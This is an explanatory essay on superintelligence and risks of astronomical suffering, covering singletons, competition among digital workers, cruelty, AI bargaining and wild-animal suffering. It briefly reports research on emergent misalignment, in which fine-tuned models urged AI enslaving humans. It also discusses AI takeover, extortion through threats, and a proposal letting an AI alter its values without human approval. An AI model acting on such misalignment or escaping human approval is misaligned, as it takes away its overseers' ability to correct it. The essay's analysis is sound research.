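# Could superintelligence prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it?

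## How could superintelligence either cause or prevent astronomical suffering?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Since the 2010s, a small group of philosophers and AI researchers has asked how such a system would affect the total amount of suffering in the universe. A superintelligence could create enormous numbers of suffering minds, either because their suffering is useful to it or because it has no reason to avoid causing it. It could also become powerful enough to stop exploitation and cruelty that people would otherwise spread into space.

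*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that superintelligence could either cause or prevent suffering on this scale. Sotala and Gloor then worked at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how humanity can best reduce suffering. Much of the writing on this subject comes from that organisation and people close to it, and tends to cover how the future could go wrong more thoroughly than how it could go right.

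### Terms and scale

Worries about superintelligence usually concern two problems, which *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a work on the legal status of AI, calls control and alignment. The control problem is whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are. The alignment problem is whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. An aligned AI pursues the goals or values its makers intended, and Sotala and Gloor mean the values of humanity at large. An uncontrolled AI has escaped human control and pursues unintended goals.

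The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligence that nobody could overrule. In a multipolar world, several powerful agents compete and none can impose rules on the rest.

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds everything Earth has seen so far. Under an earlier definition, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the suffering must be large compared with the future suffering that people could still influence. Sotala and Gloor's definition is easier to apply, since nobody has a usable figure for expected future suffering.

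The word "astronomical" is meant literally. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10^25 minds (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and they say that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), their source for the galaxies, gives larger numbers. It estimates that self-copying probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4.1 billion at 99 per cent of it. The difference hardly affects the argument, because if one in a trillion of the minds around one star lived in agony, that would already be ten trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

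These figures describe capacity and are not forecasts. Armstrong and Sandberg were studying the puzzle of why we haven't encountered aliens, and they did not predict that humanity would settle the universe the way they described. The 10^25 figure also assumes that the minds run on computers, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer.

S-risks overlap with existential risks, which Bostrom defined as threats to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risk. The 2016 essay gives a counterexample in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. Few people would say that a civilization with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one had lost its potential, yet the event would cause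 far more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history.

### Sotala and Gloor's argument

Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk is worth working on if its outcome would be severe, it has a reasonable chance of happening, and work could reduce its probability or severity. They begin their case for severity with individuals. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority rated conditions such as incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave bed as worse than death. Some people also choose voluntary euthanasia in countries that allow it. Sotala and Gloor reason that if a person can suffer a fate worse than death, a civilization can suffer one worse than extinction. The survey is weak support for so large a step because, as they acknowledge, the patients were judging the conditions in advance. But the step requires only that some lives are worse than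 no life, and that there could be a great many of them.

They then distinguish three kinds of outcome. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, part of the population at some point in time suffers so badly, and in such numbers, that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, though everyone else may be thriving. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala gave the example of one galaxy's worth of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies' worth of happy people.

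A *net suffering outcome* is a time at which more people have lives filled mainly with suffering than with happiness. Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude score: plus one for a mostly happy life, zero for never existing, and minus one for a mostly unhappy life. If the total is negative, an empty world would score higher. A world in this state might still recover, but if it never does, so that unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live, the result is a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*.

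Each of these is not necessarily worse than the one before, because the score counts lives without weighting them by how bad they are. A world in which 51 per cent of people are mildly miserable is a net suffering outcome, while Sotala's galaxy of people in terrible pain, surrounded by 500 happy galaxies, is not, even though it could easily contain more suffering.

In discussing probability, Sotala and Gloor sort the dangers by the role superintelligence plays in them. Section 4 of their paper describes two that could arise without a superintelligence but that a superintelligence could prevent. First, competition can push everyone into conditions nobody wants, because those who refuse to sacrifice their values lose to those who will sacrifice them. Second, better technology can give cruel people or harsh systems of punishment far more power to hurt.

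Section 5 covers three outcomes that a superintelligence could itself cause. The first is suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger AI that may be able to suffer. The second is mind crime, which is harm to conscious minds that an AI creates or simulates inside its own computations. The third is what Bostrom calls flawed realization, where an AI gets human values mostly right but with an error that ruins the result. The paper closes with proposals for reducing the risks, including general work on alignment.

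### Why different moral views agree, up to a point

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Under some of these views, a much greater amount of good can outweigh an increase in suffering. Under stricter ones, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering.

People can want to avoid s-risks without accepting any of this. Classical utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, count every miserable life as a loss. People who believe in rights think a mind in agony that cannot escape has had its autonomy violated. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and the victims of an s-risk would be among the worst-off beings ever. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to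 create miserable ones. Even someone who cares mainly about achievement or satisfied preferences has a reason to avoid s-risks, since beings in constant pain get little of either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites this agreement as a reason for people who are unsure which moral theory is right to work on s-risks.

The agreement on avoiding astronomical suffering is limited, and it breaks down when avoiding suffering means giving up something else of value. As Sotala and Gloor read classical utilitarianism, it could accept astronomical suffering, or even temporary net suffering, if that were unavoidable in producing a still larger amount of happiness. It rules out only pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances. A strict suffering-focused view would reject this trade-off entirely. Sotala and Gloor prefer to avoid the dispute, and recommend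 looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without increasing the other risk.

### The central premise

The argument that a superintelligence could prevent astronomical suffering rests on the claim that it could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton. Sotala and Gloor spend little time defending this claim, but as a claim about power it is close to true by definition. If no other agent can resist a system's decisions, any harm the system is physically able to stop continues only because the system allows it or does not know about it.

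A singleton's ability to prevent suffering would have limits. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, some galaxies are beyond the reach of any probe or signal from Earth, and a singleton here could not help anyone there. It would also have to know which beings suffer, and nobody has settled what consciousness requires in animals, let alone in software.

The usual account of how one system might get so far ahead goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explains that a machine clever enough to improve itself would find further improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence. If that happened to one system well before its rivals, they might never catch up. A singleton could also arise through a world government or a gradual convergence of everyone on the same values,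 but Sotala and Gloor thought neither likely to come about soon. Sotala conceded in the interview that one could frame the whole discussion around singletons instead. That seems right, since the power to prevent astronomical suffering comes from having no rivals, and superintelligence matters here because it looks like the most likely way to reach that position.

Sotala and Gloor note the similarity to an older argument about extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made it in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He reasoned that to survive for a million years, a species must push the yearly chance of every fatal accident close to zero. Human institutions have never been that competent, and during the Cuban Missile Crisis they came close to failing altogether. Minds smarter than ours might manage it. So Yudkowsky called smarter-than-human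 intelligence the way out of humanity's dangerous period and also "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He expected that success in building Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably keeps goals good for people as it improves itself, would help with nearly any other problem. Bostrom had similarly written in 2002 that superintelligence brings its own dangers but that getting it early would help reduce other risks. The passage appears in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

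A superintelligence could have the power to prevent astronomical suffering as well as human extinction, but it is less clear that it would want to prevent the suffering. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so an AI that shared human values would presumably try to keep people alive. But far fewer people want to end suffering wherever it occurs, in every kind of creature.

### Where the wider claims come from

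Writers now credit superintelligence with more possible benefits than Sotala and Gloor did. Sotala and Gloor named two things it could prevent, harmful incentives and cruelty aided by better technology. Their paper mentions wild animals only because a superintelligence might recreate their suffering by simulating evolution. The hope that advanced technology could end suffering in nature comes more from the philosopher David Pearce, whose *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) called for abolishing all suffering, and from Brian Tomasik, who has written at length on wild-animal suffering. Tomasik and later writers also suggested that a civilization from Earth might relieve suffering on other planets, or settle regions of space that a crueller civilization would otherwise take.

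These claims need more than the 2017 argument supplies. A singleton that stopped people from torturing one another would be enforcing a rule that most people already accept. Remaking ecosystems or intervening on other worlds would take far more knowledge, and values that few people now hold.

### Prevented compared with what?

The claim that superintelligence prevents suffering compares two futures but specifies only one. In the literature, the other is a future with no superintelligence, a future under an uncontrolled one, or a multipolar world, and papers often don't specify which.

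People who agree on how much suffering each possible future would contain can still disagree about whether aligned superintelligence prevents suffering, because they may compare it with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that a future without superintelligence would contain 10 units of suffering, a future under an uncontrolled superintelligence 100, a multipolar world 50, and a future under an aligned singleton 20. The aligned singleton then prevents 80 units compared with the uncontrolled superintelligence and 30 compared with the multipolar world, but adds 10 compared with a future without superintelligence.

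The right comparison depends on what the person asking can change. Someone who thinks humanity could permanently refrain from building superintelligence should compare with a future that has none. Someone who thinks it is coming regardless should instead ask what an aligned system would do better than an uncontrolled one or many competing ones. Yudkowsky held the second view in 2008, when he compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Unless something stops the dealing, a superintelligence turns up sooner or later, and it may be a good one or a terrible one. Anyone who thinks a lasting halt is possible will reject this analogy.

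Sotala and Gloor are also ambiguous about which future their section on preventable outcomes covers. In the interview, Sotala first described it as a future in which superintelligence is never built, then narrowed that to a future without a singleton. A future without a singleton could still contain several superintelligences, with none in a position to prevent much suffering. An AI with the goal of reducing suffering could even make things worse if it had rivals. As Sotala and Gloor point out, those rivals would have a reason to create suffering, or threaten to, in order to force concessions from it.

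### Ability and will

A singleton would be able to prevent suffering, but Sotala and Gloor say that whether it did so would depend on its values.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilization capable of settling space on a large scale would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilization able to do this won't necessarily do it. They point out that an estimated 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food went to waste.

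The *Beginner's guide* applies the same idea to nature. Humans do little for wild animals, and the guide suggests that the reasons could persist in far more advanced civilizations. Future agents might be indifferent, care somewhat but put other projects first, prefer to leave nature undisturbed, or fear that intervening would make things worse. Better forecasting with the help of AI would weaken that fear, but it would not make indifferent agents care or change other agents' priorities.

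There is an old philosophical reason to hope that intelligence might bring the will to prevent suffering. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that writers in the Kantian tradition have argued that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are better able to act on it. The usual case for AI risk instead assumes the "orthogonality thesis", that rationality and morality are entirely independent. If the Kantians are right, a sufficiently intelligent singleton would come to care about suffering without anyone designing it to. No superintelligence exists on which to test this, and relying on it would be reckless.

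A superintelligence aligned with human values would care about suffering only as much as those values require, yet most people in the field look to alignment to make it want to prevent astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that solving alignment is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. It may be insufficient because an AI with ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space without doing much about the suffering in it, and because a controllable superintelligence would also obey a sadist. It may be unnecessary because an AI could miss most of what people value and still never cause suffering on a vast scale, if its designers steered it away from a few specific dangers.

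The *Beginner's guide* also offers a more hopeful hypothesis, that people may discount suffering when they cannot prevent it. If so, their concern should grow with their power to help. Factory farming does not fit this hypothesis well. People cause this suffering and could stop, yet the number of land animals killed each year for meat rose from roughly 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020.

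## Could one superintelligence stop competition and cruelty from causing mass suffering?

Factory farms persist partly because farmers compete. A farmer who gives each hen more room spends more to produce each egg than the farm next door, and unless customers or the law cover the difference, the kinder farm closes. Sotala and Gloor fear that the same pressure could fall on far greater numbers of workers who exist only as software. A singleton could relieve this pressure by setting rules for every competitor at once.

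### Why competitors might run unhappy minds

The argument usually concerns uploads, also called brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. Nobody has built one. An owner with one good upload worker could copy it a million times and delete the copies that did badly, so competition could change a digital workforce much faster than a human one.

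The owner of a digital workforce might be able to adjust the workers' moods as well as their skills. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom pointed out that nobody can be sure that happy minds are the most productive under all conditions, and anxious ones might get more done. He illustrates such a worker's life with a runner on a steep treadmill whose next break is 49 years away and will also be the runner's death. If anxious workers are more productive, a firm that refuses to run them loses business to firms that get more work for the same money. An owner who hates this arrangement can leave the market but can't change it. Only an agency with power over all the firms could enforce a limit.

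He had described a more general version in "The Future of Human Evolution". Tomasik (2011) summarises it in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* as the possibility that agents built purely to compete could displace people who spend time on fun, leisure and relationships. That would be a terrible loss, but not necessarily an s-risk, because the agents that took over might feel nothing. The argument leads to mass suffering only if it also assumes that the surviving minds are conscious and that feeling bad helps them work.

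The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known account of this problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for uncoordinated competition that forces people to give up what they value. Sotala and Gloor borrow his example of military spending. Nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its army and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no government gains by going first.

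The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic, forecasting in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulated workers would spend most of their time working but would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on productivity and well-being happening to coincide, and that he gives no reason to expect a happy future if they don't.

Evidence from human psychology is mixed. Sotala and Gloor cite reviews which found that bad experiences affect people more strongly than good ones, and that people on average never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. They also cite a study of slum-dwellers who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders would guess. But evolution set the moods of all these people. Someone who could edit minds might find a worker both diligent and content, or one that worked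 hardest in terror, and we can't learn from studies of living people which is easier to find. Competition could still cause mass suffering even if unhappy minds were best at only one large category of work.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each run a billion digital workers and can make them either contented or anxious. Anxious workers produce more. The table gives each firm's profit in invented units.

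| | B's workers are contented | B's workers are anxious |
|---|---|---|
| **A's workers are contented** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A's workers are anxious** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns 4 more by making its workers anxious, and the same is true for B. So both do it, and two billion minds become anxious. The extra output drives prices down, so even the owners are worse off, earning 8 each instead of the 10 they would have earned if both had held back.

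An enforcer can change this by fining any firm that runs anxious workers. A fine of 5 is enough, since a firm gains only 4 by switching. If the enforcer catches offenders only half the time, the fine must exceed 8. The fine works without making anybody kinder, but the enforcer must be able to inspect the workers and collect the money.

If both firms instead earn 12 when all the workers are anxious, perhaps because demand is high enough to absorb the extra output, each firm prefers anxious workers to contented ones, and both will lobby against the fine. In Alexander's examples, the competitors themselves want to escape. Where the harm falls on workers who have no say, an enforcer that only helps the powerful coordinate would leave the suffering in place. To end it, the enforcer would have to care about the workers or answer to someone who did.

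*slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that people who are 95 per cent selfish might escape his traps. This works in the two-firm market if the harm is large. An owner who gives profit 95 per cent of the weight counts the gain of 4 as 3.8. If the workers' misery gets the other 5 per cent, the owner refuses to switch once that misery is equivalent to more than 76 units of profit, and the misery of a billion minds could easily be. But the reply works less well if a completely selfish third firm can enter. That firm would earn more than the others, expand, and copy its methods and workers, and the kinder owners could protect their workers only while they stayed in business.

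### Why the enforcer would have to be at the top

Governments already stop many races of this kind, for instance by banning child labour. But governments also compete with each other. If a country fined firms for running anxious workers, the firms might move their computers abroad, or the country might fall behind a rival whose army used anxious engineers.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. These powers would end this competition. He suggests that a singleton could avoid dystopian evolution by deliberately changing which traits allow an agent to prosper and multiply (the population's "fitness function"). The fine in the two-firm market is a small example of this. A singleton could also stop arms races, or a race to colonize space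 that used up shared resources.

A singleton's authority would have to cover everyone within reach. A world government would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies could defy it, and even a singleton on Earth might face pressure from extraterrestrial competitors. A singleton's rule needn't be intrusive, though. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions while its subjects pursue their own goals and hardly notice it in daily life.

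Alexander reached a similar conclusion and called for "a Gardener over the entire universe" who optimizes for human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, sympathizes with the fear but isn't convinced that it justifies a singleton. He asks how uncompetitive goodness really is, how much agents smarter than humans would coordinate anyway, and where the existing economy would go if left alone. Honest firms often beat dishonest ones because customers return to them, so the case for a singleton depends on how often decency puts agents at a competitive disadvantage.

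### When someone wants the suffering

Some people hurt others without any competitive pressure. Sotala and Gloor point to Roman audiences who watched gladiators forced to fight, and to people today who want criminals to suffer severely. They also describe Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished even "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture and that kidnapped, drugged or killed defectors.

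Human bodies limit this kind of cruelty, because victims die and a torturer can hold only so many of them. Advanced technology could remove both limits. Sotala and Gloor imagine societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, and owners who heal their slaves to hurt them again. Their largest case is an online war game whose characters are sentient. Players today often kill thousands of computer-controlled characters. If a million players each killed a thousand sentient ones, a single game would have a billion victims, even though most players would act without malice.

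The transatlantic slave trade is some evidence that new technology enlarges old cruelties. Better ships made the trade possible, and it carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whom Sotala and Gloor also cite, argue that people evolved to be numb to the suffering of large numbers, which would make a billion unseen victims easy to ignore.

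In a 2017 essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, West replies that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They buy factory-farmed meat because it is the cheapest meat, and they will buy meat grown from cells if that becomes cheaper. Machines similarly reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. West admits that this doesn't rule out massive suffering, and that efficiency itself could lead to games full of sentient characters.

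I find West's reply convincing as far as it goes, which is to cases where suffering is a by-product.

The reply fails when the buyer wants the suffering itself. A painless substitute would not satisfy a sadist or a public that wants its criminals to suffer.

A singleton could stop private cruelty more completely than any existing state, since nobody could move their servers beyond its borders. Cruelty that the public supports is harder to prevent, because if most people favour harsh punishment, a singleton that carries out their wishes would itself torture people.

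### If the singleton goes bad

Bostrom warned in 2005 that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly run state may lose ground to its rivals, its people can emigrate, other states can intervene or invade, and reformers can copy better societies elsewhere. None of these protections would work against a bad singleton. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also be permanently stable. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which certain values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

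Suppose a multipolar world would contain 50 units of suffering, a world under a good singleton 20, and a world under a bad one 100. On these invented figures, a singleton lowers expected suffering only if the chance of getting a good one exceeds 62.5 per cent. According to Tomasik, a good singleton must not blindly optimize a pointless goal, it must keep its values stable as it changes itself, and its designers must care about human values more than their own gain.

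A singleton could also fail through incompetence. In an exchange in *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one speaker argues that large organisations gradually become dysfunctional unless competition keeps them working. Bostrom answers that a singleton need not resemble a human bureaucracy, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. That would restore some of the benefits of competition, but only while the singleton allowed it.

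Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future, has given a reason to prefer many powers to one. Sotala and Gloor report his 2012 argument that civilizations might devote some resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If they generally preferred pleasure, even slightly, happiness could outweigh suffering overall, unless an uncompassionate singleton prevented anyone from creating the happiness. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering would still worry about the minority who chose to produce it, even if happiness outweighed it.

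### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

Until recently, most writing on this subject assumed that a singleton would be an AI acting for or against humanity. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has drawn attention to a third possibility, that a few people could use AI to seize power for themselves. He discussed his paper on such coups in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also lists concentration of power among a few humans separately from loss of control to AI.

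Davidson has also written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on utilitarians in AI companies, quotes this along with his remarks that "humans suck" and that current AIs are "really nice and ethical". It treats these statements as signs of a dangerous willingness to hand the world to machines, but acknowledges that he was comparing an AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

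The comparison between a human dictator and an AI ruler looks different when suffering is the main concern. A human dictator may hold grudges and enjoy revenge, which an AI with some arbitrary goal would probably not. But most dictators feel sympathy for somebody, and an indifferent AI would feel none. The good behavior of present AIs tells us little about which is worse, because an AI that seized power against people's wishes would not be a well-behaved one. Typical human behavior also tells us little, because people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity.

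There is also evidence that an AI's good behaviour can be fragile. In a *Nature* paper listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. Some of the models then gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases. These were answers to questions, and a model that talks about enslaving people may be unable to act on it. But the training data had nothing to do with enslaving anyone, so developers could produce a hostile system by accident.

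### Could treaties or cooperating AIs do the job?

Competitors might be able to set limits without a ruler. A treaty could protect digital workers while leaving taxes, territory and nearly everything else to the countries that signed it. The distinction between such a treaty and a singleton is unclear because Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a democratic world republic, and even a single moral code that everyone followed and enforced. So some people who reject a singleton but want strong treaties may mainly object to rule by one machine.

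AIs might make agreements that humans can't. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Anthony DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes AIs that can bind themselves to a policy and let others check it. Such an AI could promise to cooperate if and only if the other side had made the same promise. In the two-firm market, each firm would commit to using contented workers if its rival made the same commitment, and anxious workers otherwise. If both commit, each earns 10. A firm that refuses faces a rival with anxious workers and earns at most 8, so both commit without anyone ruling them. But if each firm earned 12 when all workers were anxious, neither would have a reason to commit.

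Research on gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt that this would happen in time. The idea is that people could lose control of the future little by little, without any AI seizing power. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of its proponents, puts the probability of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent by 2100, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Duvenaud argues that people would go from being essential producers to being "meddlesome parasites" in an economy that machines ran better. States gave citizens education and freedom because they needed capable workers and soldiers, and that need would disappear. Culture might increasingly pass from machine to machine and drift away from anything good for people.

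Aligning each AI with its operator would not be enough to prevent all this, because the operators would still be competing. Duvenaud is concerned about humans losing control, and whether that led to mass suffering would depend on whether the machines could suffer. If they could, the people most likely to object would have lost the economic and political power that once forced governments to listen.

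### How caring about suffering invites threats

An AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can immediately see what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and commit themselves to a conflict that neither wanted.

A ruthless AI could extort resources from an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. Suppose the ruthless AI can create a large number of suffering minds using 2 units of resources, and the compassionate AI regards this as a loss of 50. The ruthless AI demands 10 units for not doing it. The compassionate AI hands them over, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have given up nothing, so nobody would have had a reason to threaten it. The ruthless AI need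 not be a sadist, because it values the suffering only as a way to get resources.

The compassionate AI could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If its rivals believed this, a threat would lose them 2 and gain them nothing. But a rival might doubt the policy, or might have committed itself to the threat before learning of it. The rival then carries out the threat, and the minds suffer although both AIs would have preferred another outcome. An AI would face this problem while fighting to become a singleton, but not once it had no rivals left.

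### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is meant to redirect such threats at something harmless. Before bargaining begins, the compassionate AI builds a successor that also cares about some trivial event, such as a rival filling an empty disk with a certain string of digits. The successor considers this slightly worse than the suffering, at 51 units instead of 50, but still concedes only 10. If both threats take the same resources to make, a rival does best by threatening to fill the disk. It can extract as much as before, and if bargaining fails, it fills a disk with digits instead of causing suffering.

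This is a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni defines informally as a change to the way agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were. That guarantee is what makes it "safe", and it means the agents don't have to agree first on what a fair deal would be. They bargain as hard as they would have anyway, and only the consequences of failure change.

In another version, agents that fail to agree simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for 100 units and a real war would destroy 80. Each can expect 10 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. Tomasik warns that detailed simulations of warfare might contain minds that suffer, so the agents would need a simulation accurate enough for both to trust but not so detailed that it creates such minds.

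Advanced AIs might adopt these arrangements unprompted if they benefit everyone. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he sees several ways it could go wrong. Once failure becomes less harmful, the other side may demand more, much as insured people sometimes take more risks. Each side may also insist on the version that suits it best, reviving the original dispute. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues set out conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. One condition is that agents can verify what another agent would have done in different circumstances, which may be difficult even if they can read each other's code.

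He is also trying to work out what an agent must promise before others will join in. It might promise to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter promise would be to make the demands it would have made had it known from the start that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 per cent of everyone because it is confident that failure would do little harm, but would have demanded only 50 had it expected a refusal, keeps the first promise but breaks the stricter one.

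A surrogate goal might work only if an AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, and a sensible-looking safety rule could prevent that. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He proposes letting the AI adopt one without approval if it cannot reach any humans.

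This work is still mostly theoretical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its researchers had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies and had been studying how attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could backfire. The 2026 agenda adds tests of whether current models recommend rash commitments. DiGiovanni's impression is that the models reason poorly about the subject even when given plenty of background material.

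Surrogate goals would not stop an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake, since it would have no reason to accept a harmless substitute. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a separate agenda on preventing malevolent AI, meaning AI that would deliberately create suffering if it had the chance. One question is whether training an AI on zero-sum games teaches it spite, because hurting an opponent in those games is the same as helping oneself. Another is whether AIs that learn together might reward or punish one another during training and so strengthen whatever behaviour they prefer.

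## Could superintelligence end the suffering of wild animals?

A singleton could protect digital workers by punishing firms that mistreated them, but no one is to blame for most of the suffering in nature. Wild animals starve, fall ill and die young, and would continue to do so even if a world government ended all human cruelty. To help them, a superintelligence would have to change how animals live or what they feel.

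Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021) estimated that there are about 50 billion wild birds, roughly six for every person. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of soil arthropods worldwide at about 10^19, more than a billion per person. Nearly all of these are mites and springtails, and nobody knows whether a mite can feel anything.

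### Ten thousand eggs

If a fish population stays the same size, a female and her mate leave on average two offspring that survive to breed, however many eggs she lays. If she lays 10,000 in her life, the other 9,998 die before breeding.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng built on this arithmetic in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposed a science of animals' happiness and suffering. His table of brood sizes lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for a bullfrog, 8,500 for an American lobster and at least half a million for an eastern oyster, compared with about seven puppies for a dog. Ng thought an animal that grows up and mates probably has a good life, while one that starves or is killed by a predator before then probably has a bad one. In many species, early deaths outnumber survivors by thousands to one. Philosophers who think nature contains more suffering than happiness usually rely on some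 version of this argument.

The number of deaths is well established, but the conclusion also requires that the young can feel, and that they suffer badly enough and for long enough to outweigh whatever the survivors enjoy. How long the young live makes a large difference. If the two surviving fish live five years each and the others live a week, the others account for 95 per cent of the brood's total time alive, but only about 10 per cent if they live an hour.

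### Does evolution make failure hurt?

Ng also offered a mathematical argument. He assumed that feelings guide behaviour, that producing them uses an animal's energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling takes more of these resources than the last. Natural selection would then favour animals that get the largest difference between how success and failure feel from a given amount of resources.

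Let *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds. If C_E is the resources used for enjoyment in an animal that succeeds and C_S the resources used for suffering in one that fails, the budget is C_E + nC_S = M. The best allocation satisfies nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S), where E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering produced by one more unit of resources. When failure is common, suffering uses resources more often, so selection makes each failure hurt less. Ng argued from a diagram that this reduction would be too small to matter, and that the many sufferings would still outweigh the few enjoyments. He called this result the "Buddhist Premise".

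He later helped to correct the result in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng 2019), which showed that it depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose eight animals fail for every one that succeeds, and feeling grows as some power of the resources spent on it. If the power is 1/4, a success feels twice as good as a failure feels bad, so total suffering is four times total enjoyment. If the power is 3/4, a success feels 512 times as good as a failure feels bad, so total enjoyment is 64 times total suffering. If it is 1/2, the totals are equal. Nobody has measured the power, and the true relationship may not follow a power law.

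The correction removed support from much other work. Groff observed in *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) that authors often cite several sources for the claim that suffering predominates, and that these sources all cite Ng's original paper.

Some people have since concluded from the new version that animals almost certain to die young must feel rather little. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on superintelligence, argues against this in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026). A sea turtle that survives infancy will need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so a hatchling benefits from feeling an injury. The hatchlings that birds eat have the same nerves as the ones that escape. Hunger can't fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Internal parasites and arthritis cause pain that the animal can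 do nothing about, and selection does little to remove it. Gloor grants that the argument may hold for adult mayflies, which live only a day or two and so have little need to protect their legs from damage.

Groff, whom Gloor quotes, agrees that this style of argument is very speculative and deserves little weight. That seems right for both the 1995 model and its correction.

### The case for happier animals

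In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, Browning and Veit (2023) complain, with some justice, that pessimists list every source of misery in wild animals' lives and hardly mention the pleasures. Animals enjoy eating when they are hungry and warming up when they are cold. They play and explore, and birds probably enjoy singing. Most predators kill quickly, because struggling prey may get away. Fear may also dull pain. In one experiment, rats exposed to cats became less sensitive to pain, and an opioid-blocking drug reversed the effect.

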